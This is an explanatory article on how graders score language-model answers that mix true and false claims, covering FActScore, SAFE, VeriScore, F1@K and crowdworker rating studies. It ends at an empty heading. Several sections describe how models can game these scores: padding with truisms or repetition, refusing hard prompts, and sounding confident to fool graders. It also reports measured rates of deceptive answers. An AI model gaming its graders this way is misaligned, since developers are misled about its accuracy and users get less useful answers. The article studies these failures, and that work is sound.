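# Partial credit for answers that mix correct and incorrect claims

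## Mixed answers and the choices a grading rule makes

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often mix true and false statements in answers longer than a sentence or two. Graders have to decide how much credit to give such an answer. Researchers use grades to compare models and developers use them to train models, so this decision affects which model scores best and how future models behave.

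Suppose a user asks for a short life of Mary I of England and gets this:

> Mary I was born in 1516 and became queen of England in 1553. She was the daughter of Henry VIII and Anne Boleyn. She married Philip of Spain in 1556. She died in 1558, and Elizabeth I succeeded her.

The text contains eight claims. A claim is a short statement that gives one piece of information and that a grader can check on its own (some researchers say "atomic fact"). Six are true and two are false, since Mary's mother was Catherine of Aragon and the wedding took place in 1554. The text is therefore a mixed answer, meaning one with at least one true claim and at least one false one. It also leaves out the restoration of Catholicism and the burning of Protestants, which are most of what people remember about the reign.

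Depending on the rule, the biography scores 0, 0.5 or 0.75. Teachers know this problem, and they know that lenient marking can reward guessing. Slepkov (2013), in *Integrated Testlets and the Immediate Feedback Assessment Technique*, gave physics students half marks for finding the right option on a second try. On his five-option questions, a student who guessed blindly could expect 30% instead of 20%.

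### What the grader has to settle

The three scores differ because each method judges a different unit. All-or-nothing grading gives credit only if the whole answer contains no error, so the biography scores 0. Sentence-level grading fails the second and third sentences and passes the other two, for a score of 0.5. *Eat Your Precision* (2026), a paper on training rewards, uses a rule like this, in which a unit of roughly one sentence fails if anything in it is false. Claim-level grading judges each claim separately and then combines the verdicts, which gives six out of eight.

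The difference between sentences and claims matters because one sentence can contain both correct and incorrect claims. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) score an answer by the share of its claims that a source such as Wikipedia supports. They found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

Grading by response instead of by claim can change which model scores better. In the system card for its GPT-5 models (2025), OpenAI graded the same answers both ways, using an AI judge (a language model that grades another model's output) that searched the web for evidence. OpenAI reported that 12.7% of the claims from its o3 model were wrong, against 12.9% for GPT-4o, but that 22.0% of o3's responses contained a major error, against 20.6% of GPT-4o's. One likely reason is length, since o3 also gave more correct claims per response (7.7 against 6.8),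 and a longer answer has more chances to include an error. These gaps are too small to rely on much, because human checkers agreed with the AI judge on only 75% of claims. The newer gpt-5-thinking did far better, with errors in 4.5% of claims and major errors in 4.8% of responses, while giving 7.2 correct claims per response.

The unit of credit matters most when an answer requires several linked facts. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) rescored three models' answers to questions that required one, two or three such facts. When only a complete chain earned credit, recall fell by an average of 34.4 points from one-link to three-link questions. The drop was 13.6 points when each correct link earned credit, so more than half of the original drop came from the scoring rule. Precision was low under both rules, so the lack of partial credit cannot explain it.

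Grading rules also differ in how they weight claims. Min and colleagues count every claim equally, so naming the wrong mother lowers the score of Mary's biography as much as giving the wrong wedding year. OpenAI's split between major and minor errors is a crude alternative. *Eat Your Precision* gives credit only to units that are both correct and necessary, so filler claims, which are true but don't help answer the question, earn no credit.

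A grading rule also has to set a penalty for omissions, even if that penalty is zero. Factual precision is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims in the answer, so it ignores what is missing. Min and colleagues illustrate this with another biography of Mary I, which is highly precise but never explains how she got back into the line of succession and became queen. Factual recall measures how much of the wanted information the answer contains. Since nobody can list everything true about a person, researchers often pick a number K of true claims that would satisfy a reader. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) follows earlier work in defining recall as the number of true claims in the answer divided by K, capped at 1, and in combining precision P and recall R into one score, F1@K = 2PR/(P + R).

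A rule that mainly rewards what an answer includes has the opposite weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) notes that longer answers have more chances to satisfy a criterion on HealthBench, a medical test graded against lists of criteria. OpenAI therefore subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. This adjustment moves GPT-5.1 from ahead of GPT-5 (64.2 to 63.1) to behind it (50.9 to 57.7).

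A grader also has to handle claims and non-claims that can't simply be marked right or wrong. If the biography added that Mary disliked oysters, the claim would be unsupported, because an encyclopedia probably wouldn't mention it. The claim about Anne Boleyn is contradicted, meaning there is evidence against it. Many rules treat unsupported and contradicted claims alike, though OpenAI's claim-by-claim checks on public benchmarks allow a verdict of "unsure".

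A hedge is wording that marks a claim as uncertain, as in "probably in 1556". If the date is wrong, a grader can ignore the hedge or give some credit for it. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tried several classroom marking schemes on language models, including confidence-based marking, which sets the points for right and wrong answers by the stated level of confidence. A low-confidence answer earns 1 point if right and 0 if wrong, a medium-confidence answer 2 or −2, and a high-confidence answer 3 or −6. High confidence gives the highest expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 0.8.

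Abstention means declining to answer a question or to make a claim. Under plain right-or-wrong marking, "I don't know" gets the same zero as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that abstaining is then never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used such marking and only one gave any credit for admitting ignorance. In their formal argument, they count a biography with a single falsehood as an error, though they grant that degrees of error would be more natural there. The argument therefore does not settle how much credit a mixed answer should get.

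Other rules penalize abstention less. Min and colleagues leave abstentions out of the average. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right answers and counts an abstention as zero, so a system that always answers and is right half the time scores the same as one that never answers.

### From a score to a training signal

Grades shape a model most directly through reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers, a grader gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. People cannot grade millions of answers, so developers often collect a smaller set of human judgements and use it to train a reward model, a second model that predicts the score a person would give. Many set-ups add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting behaviour. The penalty limits how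 much a bad grading rule can change the model's behaviour, but it does not correct the rule.

Truth affects this process only through the grader. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, that reward models learn this preference, and that training then produces confidence rather than accuracy. OpenAI describes a similar danger in the GPT-5 card, where a model may learn to sound sure or to trick a fallible grader because successful attempts earn a high reward. OpenAI responded by giving the model tasks it could not complete, with broken tools or missing inputs, and rewarding it for honestly admitting failure. On questions about images that the testers had removed, gpt-5-thinking gave deceptive responses 9% of the time, compared with 87% for o3. The two models also differ in other ways, so the new reward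 may not explain the whole difference.

### Accuracy, honesty, calibration and attempt rate

Accuracy means that claims are true, while honesty, as the word is used here, means asserting only what one has grounds to believe. A model that guesses the year of Mary's wedding and flatly states the correct answer, 1554, is accurate but not honest. A model can also be honest but wrong, as when it repeats a mistake from a normally reliable source. A grader who compares the text with an encyclopedia cannot tell whether the model had grounds for its claims, and this is the main difficulty in using factual scores to teach honesty.

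Measuring honesty directly requires evidence about how the model produced its answer. OpenAI defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or its actions, and looks for it by monitoring the reasoning text the model writes before answering. In the company's simulations, "concealed uncertainty", one of the categories it tracks, was 10% lower in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5.

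Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 95% of the claims it holds with 0.95 confidence should be true. Kalai and colleagues propose a behavioural version that doesn't require the model to state probabilities. Testers announce a confidence threshold, and the model should answer when its confidence is above the threshold and abstain otherwise. Attempt rate is the share of questions a model answers, or the number of claims it makes.

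Accuracy alone can hide large differences in how often models attempt an answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly. The error rates differ because gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions and o4-mini on 1%, according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a companion article to the paper. Subtracting the percentage wrong from the percentage right gives −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini and −51 for o4-mini.

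*Check The Scoreboard* found that multiple-choice tests with a penalty for wrong answers ranked 31 models much as plain accuracy did, and so did confidence-based marking. Schemes that asked models to eliminate wrong options, or to try again after an error, changed the order more. The study only gave the models new instructions, so its results don't show how a model would behave after training under a penalty.

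### Eight claims and the break-even probability

A small example helps compare the incentives under different rules. A model can make eight independent claims in answer to a question. Five each have a 0.95 chance of being true, and the other three each have a 0.5 chance. The model may state only the five likelier claims, or all eight.

| | Five claims | Eight claims |
|---|---|---|
| Expected precision | 0.95 | 0.78 |
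| Expected true claims | 4.75 | 6.25 |
| Expected false claims | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Chance of no error at all | 0.77 | 0.10 |

The longer answer has one and a half more true claims on average, but it will almost certainly contain a mistake. Which answer is better depends on its use. Someone looking for leads to check may well want all eight claims, while someone about to print the answer wants the shorter one with five.

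A grading rule encourages adding a claim when the claim's chance of being true is above the rule's break-even probability, the point at which adding it starts to raise the expected score. If a rule adds 1 point for each true claim and subtracts a penalty c for each false one, a claim with probability p of being true changes the expected score by p − (1 − p)c, which is positive when p exceeds c/(1 + c). Kalai and colleagues use the reverse calculation for single questions, setting the penalty at t/(1 − t) to make the break-even probability t. A penalty of 1 gives a break-even probability of 0.5, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. With a penalty of 1, both versions of the example score 4.5, so the rule favors neither.

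Under precision, the break-even probability varies from answer to answer, because adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim is more likely to be true than the answer's existing claims are on average. Suppose an answer has n claims whose average probability of being true is m, so that its expected precision is m. Adding a claim that is true with probability p changes the expected precision to (nm + p)/(n + 1). This is greater than m exactly when nm + p > nm + m, that is, when p > m.

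Adding a claim to the five-claim answer therefore raises expected precision only if the claim has more than a 0.95 chance of being true. Adding one claim with a 0.5 chance lowers expected precision from 0.95 to 0.875, a second lowers it to 0.82, and a third to 0.78. A claim with a 0.9 chance would also lower the score, even if it was what the user wanted to know. But a model that knows little about its subject, and whose claims average a 0.3 chance of being true, would raise its score by adding claims with a 0.5 chance. The threshold is highest for the models whose claims are most reliable. Filler also raises the score. Adding "Mary was a human being" to the five claims increases expected precision to 0.96.

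Including recall in the score makes less certain claims worth adding. If a reader wants eight pieces of information, so that K is 8, an answer with n claims of which S are true has an F1@K of 2S/(n + 8). The five-claim answer then scores 0.73 on average and the eight-claim answer scores 0.78. Adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's probability of being true is more than half the answer's current expected score, or about 0.37 for the five-claim version. Training on this score therefore encourages a model to state all three guesses as flatly as everything else.

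## FActScore: the share of claims that are supported

Min and colleagues built FActScore to test the factual precision of biographies. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking claims one by one has since become the standard way to look for false statements in open-ended answers.

### From a biography to a score

Min and colleagues picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages and asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI for a biography of each. The first two were OpenAI models from 2022, and PerplexityAI combined a language model with a search engine. InstructGPT drafted a list of the claims in each biography, and human annotators corrected it. Other annotators then labelled a claim "irrelevant" if it clearly had no place in the biography. Otherwise they checked it against English Wikipedia and labelled it "supported" or "not supported". The biographies averaged between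 26 and 41 claims, depending on the system, and each cost about $4 to check.

An answer's score is its factual precision, and a model's FActScore is the average of those scores over the prompts it answered. In the paper's opening illustration, one answer scores 66.7% and another 10.0%. A rule that requires support for every claim would give both answers zero, although the first is far more reliable.

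The formula assumes that whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict or repeat itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia fit the first and third assumptions fairly well. Two annotators who labelled the same biographies agreed on 96% of claims for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. Their agreement doesn't show that every claim matters equally, which is a judgement about what matters to readers.

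| System | Supported (%) | Not supported (%) | Irrelevant (%) | Abstained (%) | FActScore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.3 | 43.2 | 14.0 | 0.5 | 42.5 |
| ChatGPT | 50.0 | 27.5 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 58.3 |
| PerplexityAI | 64.9 | 11.1 | 14.8 | 9.3 | 71.5 |

Irrelevant claims stay in the denominator, so they lower the score as much as unsupported ones do. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person, and excluding irrelevant claims would raise its score from 71.5% to about 85%. FActScore leaves abstentions out of the average, so a refusal carries no penalty. Scoring each abstention zero would shrink ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT from 15.8 points to 7.7, though zero would be a harsh penalty for admitting ignorance.

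All three systems are long obsolete, but the pattern of their errors is still useful to know. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the rarest. Claims late in a biography were less accurate than early ones, perhaps because training text mentions basics such as nationality more often, or because one error leads to another. ChatGPT's sentences averaged 4.4 claims each, which helps explain why so many of them mixed supported and unsupported claims.

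To avoid the cost of annotators, Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which a language model reads retrieved Wikipedia passages and judges each claim true or false. The best variant for each system came within two points of the human score, but that accuracy applies to average scores, not to individual claims. ChatGPT was better at checking individual claims, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported ones, so it tended to overrate the systems. A weaker checker made errors in both directions that cancelled out. Such errors do little harm when ranking models but are more worrying in training, because a model can learn to make the kinds of false claim that its checker tends to accept.

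### Error rates per claim in 2026

No single recent figure replaces the 58.3% for ChatGPT, because the rate depends heavily on the questions. On LongFact, a set of prompts about well-documented topics, models in the GPT-5 family get only about 1% of claims wrong even without web search, Fan and colleagues note. Their own test has 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and coding, each with follow-up questions, and it requires the model to cite sources. There the best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had an error rate of about 30%, and the same model without search about 60%. The standard is also stricter than FActScore's. A claim fails if the cited source doesn't exist or doesn't contain the stated detail, so a true claim with a bad citation counts as an error. (For the coding questions, about a fifth of the set, the judge gives one verdict per answer.)

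Another 2026 audit, *LLMPEDIA*, separates false claims from claims that nobody could check. It examined 20,092 claims in encyclopedia articles that language models wrote from memory. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of true claims fell from 94% to 56%, but the share of false claims stayed under 2%. The rest were unverifiable, but FActScore would record the whole change as a drop from 94 to 56.

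*LLMPEDIA* concludes that the model does not assert more falsehoods about obscure subjects, and that there is too little evidence to check its claims about them. The audit can't establish that, since an unverifiable claim may well be false. But it casts doubt on the older finding about rare people, because some of ChatGPT's fall to 16% may reflect sparse Wikipedia pages instead of invented facts.

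Refusals also complicate comparisons. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) counts the software packages that coding models invent. Across five recent models, between 3.63% and 5.02% of the package names mentioned did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per mention but the lowest rate per answer (2.15%), mainly because it refused 31.51% of the prompts and each refusal counted as an answer without an error.

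OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a similar gap between the accuracy of claims and of whole answers. In conversations where users had flagged factual errors, the model's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its answers were only 3% less likely to contain an error because it made more claims in each. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for OpenAI's next major model, reports results only for whole answers, measuring whether an answer contains any error and whether it repeats the error that the user flagged.

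### Counting what an answer leaves out

Precision doesn't measure how much a model said. When Min and colleagues ran their automatic version on newer models, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography to ChatGPT's 37, and it refused less often. Two small open models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both scored around 40%, but Alpaca made about 7 supported claims per biography and Vicuna about 18.

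In 2024, Wei and colleagues addressed this with an automatic checker called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) and a score called F1@K. SAFE extracts claims from an answer, rewrites them so that each makes sense alone, and discards those it classifies as irrelevant. For each remaining claim, it runs five Google searches, using the results of each to write the next query. It then labels the claim according to whether the results support it.

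Because SAFE uses only the short snippets on a results page, it can reject a true claim whose evidence lies deeper in a document, or accept a false one that a snippet seems to confirm. Fan and colleagues compared SAFE with human labels on about 120 claims from answers to research questions. SAFE matched the humans 81.8% of the time on whether the cited source contained the claimed content. A judge that read full documents matched them 87.9% of the time, and the two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

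Under F1@K, an answer earns full recall once it has K supported claims, so K determines which guesses are worth making. In the earlier example K was 8, and the eight-claim answer scored higher than the five-claim one. With K at 5, the shorter answer scores 0.95 and the longer one 0.87, because the shorter answer already has nearly full recall.

A large K rewards even wild guesses. Until an answer has K supported claims, the break-even probability for adding another claim is half the answer's expected score. For the five-claim answer and a K of 26, that is 4.75/31, or about 0.15. Once the answer is certain to contain K supported claims, recall can't rise any further, and the break-even probability returns to roughly the average probability of the claims already there. The rule therefore encourages a model to guess freely until it has K supported claims and to be careful afterwards.

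K is usually based on the answers of the models being tested. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, set it to the median number of claims in those answers, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for a set of ordinary chatbot prompts. An answer therefore counts as complete if it is as full as the models' typical answer, whatever the reader needed. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the same score as its main measure but sets K to the median number of supported claims, which can't be higher than the median number of all claims.

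Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favors longer outputs. One version of GPT-3.5 wrote about 16 sentences per answer and averaged 56.0 on their test, while a later version wrote about 9 and averaged 43.5. They attribute the drop to lower recall. In their audit, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues found that changing K could move F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

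### VeriScore and claims that nobody can check

FActScore and SAFE assume that an answer consists entirely of checkable claims. Song and colleagues give the example of an answer that compares a plant pigment to a superhero's cape. SAFE extracts the comparison as a claim and searches for evidence for it. Advice, opinions and invented examples can lower a score in the same way.

VeriScore is an alternative that extracts only statements about events or states in the world that evidence could confirm or refute. Its extractor reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so that it can replace "she" or "the film" with a name. VeriScore then searches Google once per claim, judges the claim on up to ten results, and computes F1@K. Annotators preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgements. The number of claims extracted also varies sensibly by genre, from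 2.31 per sentence when a model continues a nonfiction book to 0.03 when it writes a story.

This repair keeps a helpful analogy from lowering the score. It also lets a model replace a checkable statement with an opinion without losing precision. For example, writing "Mary's marriage was unwise" instead of "Mary married in 1556" avoids the risk of giving an unsupported date.

Even when only verifiable claims are counted, a search may not settle them. Song and colleagues had people check 320 extracted claims against search results. The results supported 176 and contradicted only 9, leaving 135 undecided. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore groups them with the undecided claims as "unsupported". Most of the claims it penalizes have therefore not been shown to be false. One such claim was that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868.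 No search result mentioned both the era and the stuffed tigers, and further searching found no evidence either way.

### Answers that defeat the count

The easiest way to raise a precision score is to add claims that cannot be wrong. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained two language models to write biographies full of either truisms or repetition. One of the models, Mistral-7B, had a FActScore of 54.0% for ordinary biographies, 83.0% for truisms and 78.0% for repetitive texts. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% with truisms. Mistral's score under SAFE's claim checking also rose, from 61.7% to 84.8% with truisms and 80.6% with repetition.

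Jiang and colleagues also took ordinary biographies, falsified about half of their supported claims and appended filler. With enough filler, the corrupted versions outscored the originals. The models learned these habits from examples written to teach them, so the results show that the score is easy to inflate, but not how quickly a model would learn to inflate it during reinforcement learning.

Recall makes the problem worse if the checker counts repeated claims. An answer that paraphrases "Mary was a human being" K times has perfect precision and perfect recall, so its F1@K is 1. SAFE's relevance check might remove some of these repeats, but Song and colleagues found that its extractor often produced overlapping claims by itself. From one sentence, it extracted four claims: that Longwood House is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world.

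CORE, the fix Jiang and colleagues propose, filters claims before they are checked. If one claim follows from another, only one of the two can stay. The filter then prefers claims that would be surprising given facts true of almost everybody, such as "is a person" or "breathes". With the filter, Mistral's ordinary biographies still scored 49.6%, while its truisms fell to 36.2% and its repetitive texts to 21.9%. GPT-2's truisms fell to 0.68%. However, surprise is a poor guide to importance, since the claim that Mary disliked oysters would easily pass the filter.

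Claims that depend on an earlier error cause a different problem. Suppose a biography of Mary names Anne Boleyn as her mother and adds that her mother was beheaded in 1536. Anne Boleyn was beheaded that year, but Mary's mother, Catherine of Aragon, died of natural causes. The claim passes if the extractor writes "Anne Boleyn was beheaded in 1536" but fails if it writes "Mary's mother was beheaded in 1536". The human annotators could label claims built on an unsupported one "irrelevant", so the model lost credit for both claims. The automatic version labels claims only true or false, and a true statement about the wrong person can earn credit.

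Averaging also hides this kind of dependence. If the three guesses in the eight-claim answer are either all true or all false, as they would be if all three concerned a person whom the model might have misidentified, expected precision is still 0.78, the same as when the guesses were independent. But all three guesses are now false half the time, and the chance of an answer with no error rises from 0.10 to 0.39. Many readers would care about that difference, but a rule based on expected precision gives a model no incentive to account for it.

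True claims can also mislead in combination. An answer could state that Edward VI named Lady Jane Grey as his heir, that her supporters proclaimed her queen in July 1553, and that Mary died in 1558. Every claim is correct, but a reader would conclude that Mary never reigned. None of the claims contains that false message, which helps explain why Min and colleagues warn that their score may not suit writing with deliberate or implied deception.

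Splitting can also lose the link between two facts. Song and colleagues discuss a statement that a karate championship "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A checker can confirm the victory and the reputation without testing whether the victory strengthened the reputation. VeriScore is designed to keep such statements whole, but long claims are harder to verify and more likely to be marked unsupported.

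Weighting claims equally is most misleading when one mistake matters far more than everything else. If an answer about a medicine makes 19 true claims and one false claim that gives ten times the safe dose, it scores 95%. An answer with the right dose, eight other true claims and the wrong year of approval scores 90%. The more claims a model writes, the less a dangerous error lowers the score. In a biography of 61 claims, about GPT-4's average, one false claim lowers the score by 1.6 points.

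A grader could give the dose a weight of 20 and every other claim a weight of 1, which would cut the first answer's score to 49%. But somebody would have to choose those weights for every question, and annotators who agree about what Wikipedia supports may disagree about which claims matter most. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because a sentence counts for more when the extractor splits it into more claims. For ordinary text, the effect on average scores may be small. When Jiang and colleagues switched FActScore to a method that splits text more finely, the score of Mistral's ordinary biographies only fell from 54.0% to 53.9%.

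### Training on precision alone

A model maximizes its expected FActScore by making only the claim it is most confident in, because adding any less certain claim lowers expected precision. If another part of the reward requires a longer answer, the model can most easily lengthen it with truisms and paraphrases.

A model can also raise its score by refusing prompts on which it is likely to score lower than on the rest, because abstentions are left out of the average. ChatGPT scored 80% on the most famous people and 16% on the rarest. On a test split evenly between these groups, it would score 48% by answering every question and 80% by refusing those about the rarest people. Its answers about the most famous people would be the same in both cases, and refusing would deprive readers of the true claims about the rarest people along with the false ones.

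FActScore also favours answers that stay close to Wikipedia. It penalises a true statement that Wikipedia omits as much as an invented one, so training on the score discourages the obscure knowledge that is hardest to find elsewhere. That would suit a tool meant to summarise Wikipedia, but it is a serious loss for a research assistant. A wider evidence source would reduce the loss only as far as the checker could find and read the relevant documents.

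Min and colleagues recommend publishing the abstention rate and the average number of claims next to FActScore. Readers could then spot a model that had learned to answer only easy questions and to keep its answers short. But a training reward has to be a single number, so a developer must still decide how many extra true claims make up for a false one.

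## Crowdworkers: overall quality ratings and checks for factual errors

Developers often let the people who rate answers decide how much a false claim should lower the score. In holistic grading, a rater reads the whole answer and gives it one score, or picks the better of two answers, without listing the claims. No deduction is fixed in advance, and a rater who doesn't notice a false claim takes nothing off for it. Many raters are crowdworkers, people who do short online tasks for pay. Researchers have tested how often crowdworkers notice factual errors and how much they take off for them.

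### Refusals cost more than factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and people wrote the rest. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. These included factual errors, refusals of reasonable requests, repetition, irrelevant material, and inconsistency with the request, such as a summary that changes what the article said.

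The researchers then fitted a regression to estimate how many points the quality score falls when each kind of error is present. Refusing lowered the score the most. Factual errors and inconsistencies also lowered it, but by much less. Six of the ten kinds had some effect, and the other four were the rarest.

A small deduction for factual errors could be reasonable, since a how-to guide with one wrong detail may still be useful, whereas a refusal leaves the user with nothing. But the regression can't separate how much raters mind an error from how often they notice it. It also relies on error marks from crowdworkers, who miss most factual errors, as the next experiment showed. If many texts they marked as error-free contain errors, the estimated deduction is too small.

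Crowdworkers also had trouble judging accuracy separately from a text's other qualities. As an attention check, the study included texts that answered a different request from the one shown. The error checkers marked these texts as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though answering the wrong request doesn't make a statement false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick overall impression and then see errors that fit it. Checkers agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), which anyone can spot without looking anything up.

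### Assertive wording hides errors

In the second experiment, five models produced 1,500 texts. Many were written under instructions to sound cautious and unsure, to sound authoritative and persuasive, or to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers, who did not see these instructions, again rated quality or marked errors. The three authors also checked 300 of the texts to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of texts in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

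| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers (%) | Authors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 |

Crowdworkers marked errors at about a fifth of the authors' rate in texts written without an instruction about tone, about one eleventh in authoritative texts, and more than half in cautious texts. The authors found the fewest errors in the cautious texts, partly because these were shorter and claimed less, but crowdworkers marked errors in them most often.

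The 300 checked texts include about 60 per instruction, so each of the authors' percentages is based on between 6 and 15 faulty texts. Some of the differences between tones may therefore be due to chance. The gap between crowdworkers and authors is too wide to be due to chance, except perhaps for the cautious texts.

Haste probably explains much of the gap. Error checkers were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair of texts, given that they earned £0.60 per pair and their median pay was over £13 an hour.

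Hosking and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.68 between a text's assertiveness and its quality score, compared with 0.53 for complexity, and cautious texts scored lowest. The correlation doesn't show that assertiveness raises scores, because better answers may also sound more confident. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality score. This training may have made it more assertive, but the two models differ in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

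Checkers marked each kind of error only as present or absent, so a summary with one wrong date counted the same as one with six invented facts. The study therefore can't show how much a rating falls with each additional error.

### One error, three errors and worse errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, varied the number and severity of errors directly. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, and corrected by hand those that didn't follow instructions. Some versions were accurate, while others contained one minor error, about three minor errors or about three major ones. The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, and the major ones were false facts and bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress, or practising "Floga", a blend of yoga and flute-playing.

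Raters saw two versions side by side and chose the better one or declared a tie. Wu and Aji converted these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A version rated A has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)) against a version rated B, with a tie counting as half a win. The 377 crowdworkers made 5,280 comparisons. Another 20 people, all with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, made 200. The table shows the ratings of the 100-word answers and the accurate answer's expected score against each faulty one, calculated from the formula.

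| Errors in the answer | Crowdworkers' rating | Accurate answer's expected score | Graduates' rating | Accurate answer's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1091 | | 1162 | |
| One minor | 1074 | 0.52 | 1137 | 0.54 |
| About three minor | 1032 | 0.58 | 1024 | 0.69 |
| About three major | 1025 | 0.59 | 892 | 0.83 |

Neither group treated the first error as disqualifying. Crowdworkers deducted 17 points for the first error and about 21 for each of the next two, so the total deduction grew roughly in line with the number of errors. Graduates deducted 25 points for the first error and about 56 for each of the next two. The groups differed most in how they treated severity. Replacing three minor errors with three major ones lowered graduates' scores by 132 points and crowdworkers' by only 7. Crowdworkers apparently penalized Floga about as heavily as a wrong number.

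The graduates' ratings are rough because each is based on only about 33 comparisons. Each of the crowdworkers' ratings is based on 880, so their indifference to how serious the errors were is harder to dismiss.

Crowdworkers gave length more weight than graduates did. They rated an accurate 50-word answer at 970, well below the 100-word answer with three major errors. Among graduates, halving the length of an accurate answer lowered its rating by 133 points, about as much as three minor errors did. A model trained on either group's ratings would be rewarded for writing longer answers, even if the extra length added a few minor errors.

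### Does one mistake sink an answer?

Other researchers have described much harsher raters. *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (2023) introduces SRLScore, a program that breaks sentences into parts, such as who did what, when and where, and checks how well the parts of a summary match the source article. After looking at cases where the program and human raters disagreed, its developers concluded that people cut the score drastically for even a single mistake, which they call "strike-out scoring". In one example, a summary correctly reported a cricketer's retirement but called him James Tremlett instead of Chris. SRLScore gave it 0.87, while the human score was 0.

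One possible explanation is that raters' harshness depends on the question they are asked. Hosking and colleagues asked how good a text was, whereas these raters had to say whether a summary agreed with its source. Raters may treat a wrong name as a failure when checking for agreement but as a minor flaw when judging overall quality.

The way researchers collected the labels suggests a simpler explanation, that raters had no way to give the Tremlett summary partial credit. The examples come from a dataset that Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) built for *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, using crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Three workers read each summary one sentence at a time, next to the full article, and answered yes or no to whether the sentence was consistent with the article. The majority answer decided each sentence, and a summary's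 score was the share of its sentences judged consistent. The Tremlett summary belongs to a set in which every summary is one sentence long, so its score could only be 0 or 1.

In the other half of the dataset, where summaries have several sentences, the same procedure does give partial credit. A three-sentence summary with one bad sentence scores 0.67, however many errors that sentence contains. The workers also had to fail ungrammatical sentences, so a zero doesn't always mean somebody found a false claim. They often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.34 for the one-sentence summaries and 0.51 for the longer ones.

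The SRLScore developers suspect that automatic measures would agree better with human ratings if they adopted strike-out scoring. That may well be true for the one-sentence summaries, but the measure would then reflect the format of the raters' answer form rather than their sense of how bad a mistake is.

Wu and Aji's experiment is a better test of whether the question matters, because raters also compared the same answers for accuracy alone. Crowdworkers penalized errors less when judging accuracy, rating accurate answers 20 points above those with three minor errors, compared with 59 points when judging overall quality. They even rated accurate short answers (963) as less accurate than long answers with three minor errors (1036). Among graduates, a single minor error lowered the rating by 25 points for overall quality and 90 for accuracy. This fits the idea that the question matters, but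 with so few comparisons the difference could be noise.

Hosking and colleagues had their error checkers also give each text an overall score. These scores followed the error marks more closely than did the scores of people who had never seen the list of errors. They attribute this to priming, meaning that the list drew attention to the errors. But part of the effect must arise because one person's score and error marks will agree better than two people's. The list did not make raters stricter on average. Averaged over the systems, scores were 3.59 with the list and 3.65 without it in the first experiment, and 3.60 with it and 3.53 without it in the second.

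This evidence suggests that the response options on a rating form matter more than the wording of its questions. With a yes-or-no question, an answer gets no credit if the rater notices any error. Asking about accuracy instead of quality changes little if the rater can't find the errors.

### How often people judge a sentence correctly

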